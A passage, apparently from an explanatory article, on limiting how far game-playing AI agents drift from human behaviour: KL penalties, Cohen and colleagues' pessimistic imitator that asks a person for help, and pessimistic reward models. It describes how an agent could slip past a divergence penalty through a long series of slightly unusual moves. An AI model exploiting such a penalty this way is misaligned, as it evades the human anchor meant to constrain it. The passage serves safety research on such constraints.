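Other features of the game-playing agents make the problem less severe. In Diplomacy, the search considers only the actions that are most likely under the human model on each turn. This rules out a sudden move that nobody would make, but not a long series of slightly unusual ones. Games also end, and each new one starts with a fresh history. The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that a particular algorithm will find it, and a search that looks one turn ahead is less likely to find an elaborate one.

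The size of the penalty still has to be chosen carefully. In the 50-turn example, a penalty of λ = 0.1 on the whole game's divergence would subtract 0.94 points, so in a 25-point game the agent would still benefit from adopting a strange style that raised its simulated score by one point. With piKL-BR's penalty, which applies only to the current move, the first strange move would have to be worth about 0.69 points and the later ones hardly anything extra.

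### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen and two co-authors had developed in 2022. It ranks all the possible models of the person by how well the evidence supports them. It keeps the nth model if

w(n) ≥ α [w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n)],

where w is a model's current weight and α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, the imitator asks a person what to do.

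Suppose two models remain in the matching game. One predicts that people play A 90% of the time, and the other predicts that they play B 90% of the time. The pessimistic imitator plays A and B 10% of the time each and asks for help the other 80%. An ordinary imitator with equal confidence in the two models would play each letter half the time. An agent anchored to the pessimistic imitator may also ask for help instead of acting.

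If the correct model of the person is among those that remain, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. The agent then diverges from the person no more than it diverges from the imitator, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Under such a limit, the agent cannot take an action that the person would never take. To make it at least 99% likely that the correct model always remains, α has to be less than 1% of that model's initial weight. That weight could be extremely small, which would require an even smaller α. Lowering α keeps more models, which leads to more disagreement and more requests.

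Requests become rarer over time. The earlier work proved that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over infinitely many steps, which still allows a slow decline. For example, if the probability at step t were 1/√t, the sum would be finite, but the agent would make about 2,000 requests in its first million steps.

An agent can't make such requests in many coordination tasks. A Hanabi player can't ask what a hint meant, and a driver approaching a junction has no time to consult anyone. The agent would also make requests most often when it is least sure of the local convention, which is when it needs to act as its partner expects. Requests would be more practical during training, or in slower tasks where the partner can answer.

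Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it experimentally. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models, but they are reluctant to rely on this approximation where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also accept that staying near human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

Related work on language models applies pessimism to the reward instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. A KL penalty made the final policy much better with an ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one the policy did better without the penalty, even though it ended up far from where it started. This suggests that staying close to the anchor partly substitutes for knowing where the reward estimates are unreliable,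 though it doesn't address the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

In a game, the corresponding step would be to judge each action by whichever of several partner models gives the worst result. Suppose two clones trained on the same data both follow the human convention 90% of the time if the agent does not press the useless button. If it does press, one follows the convention 99% of the time and the other only 60%. A pessimistic agent would value pressing at 0.60 and not pressing at 0.90, so it would prefer not to press. It would still need a human anchor to choose between conventions that work with all the partner models, because pessimism about rewards gives it no reason to prefer the more familiar one.
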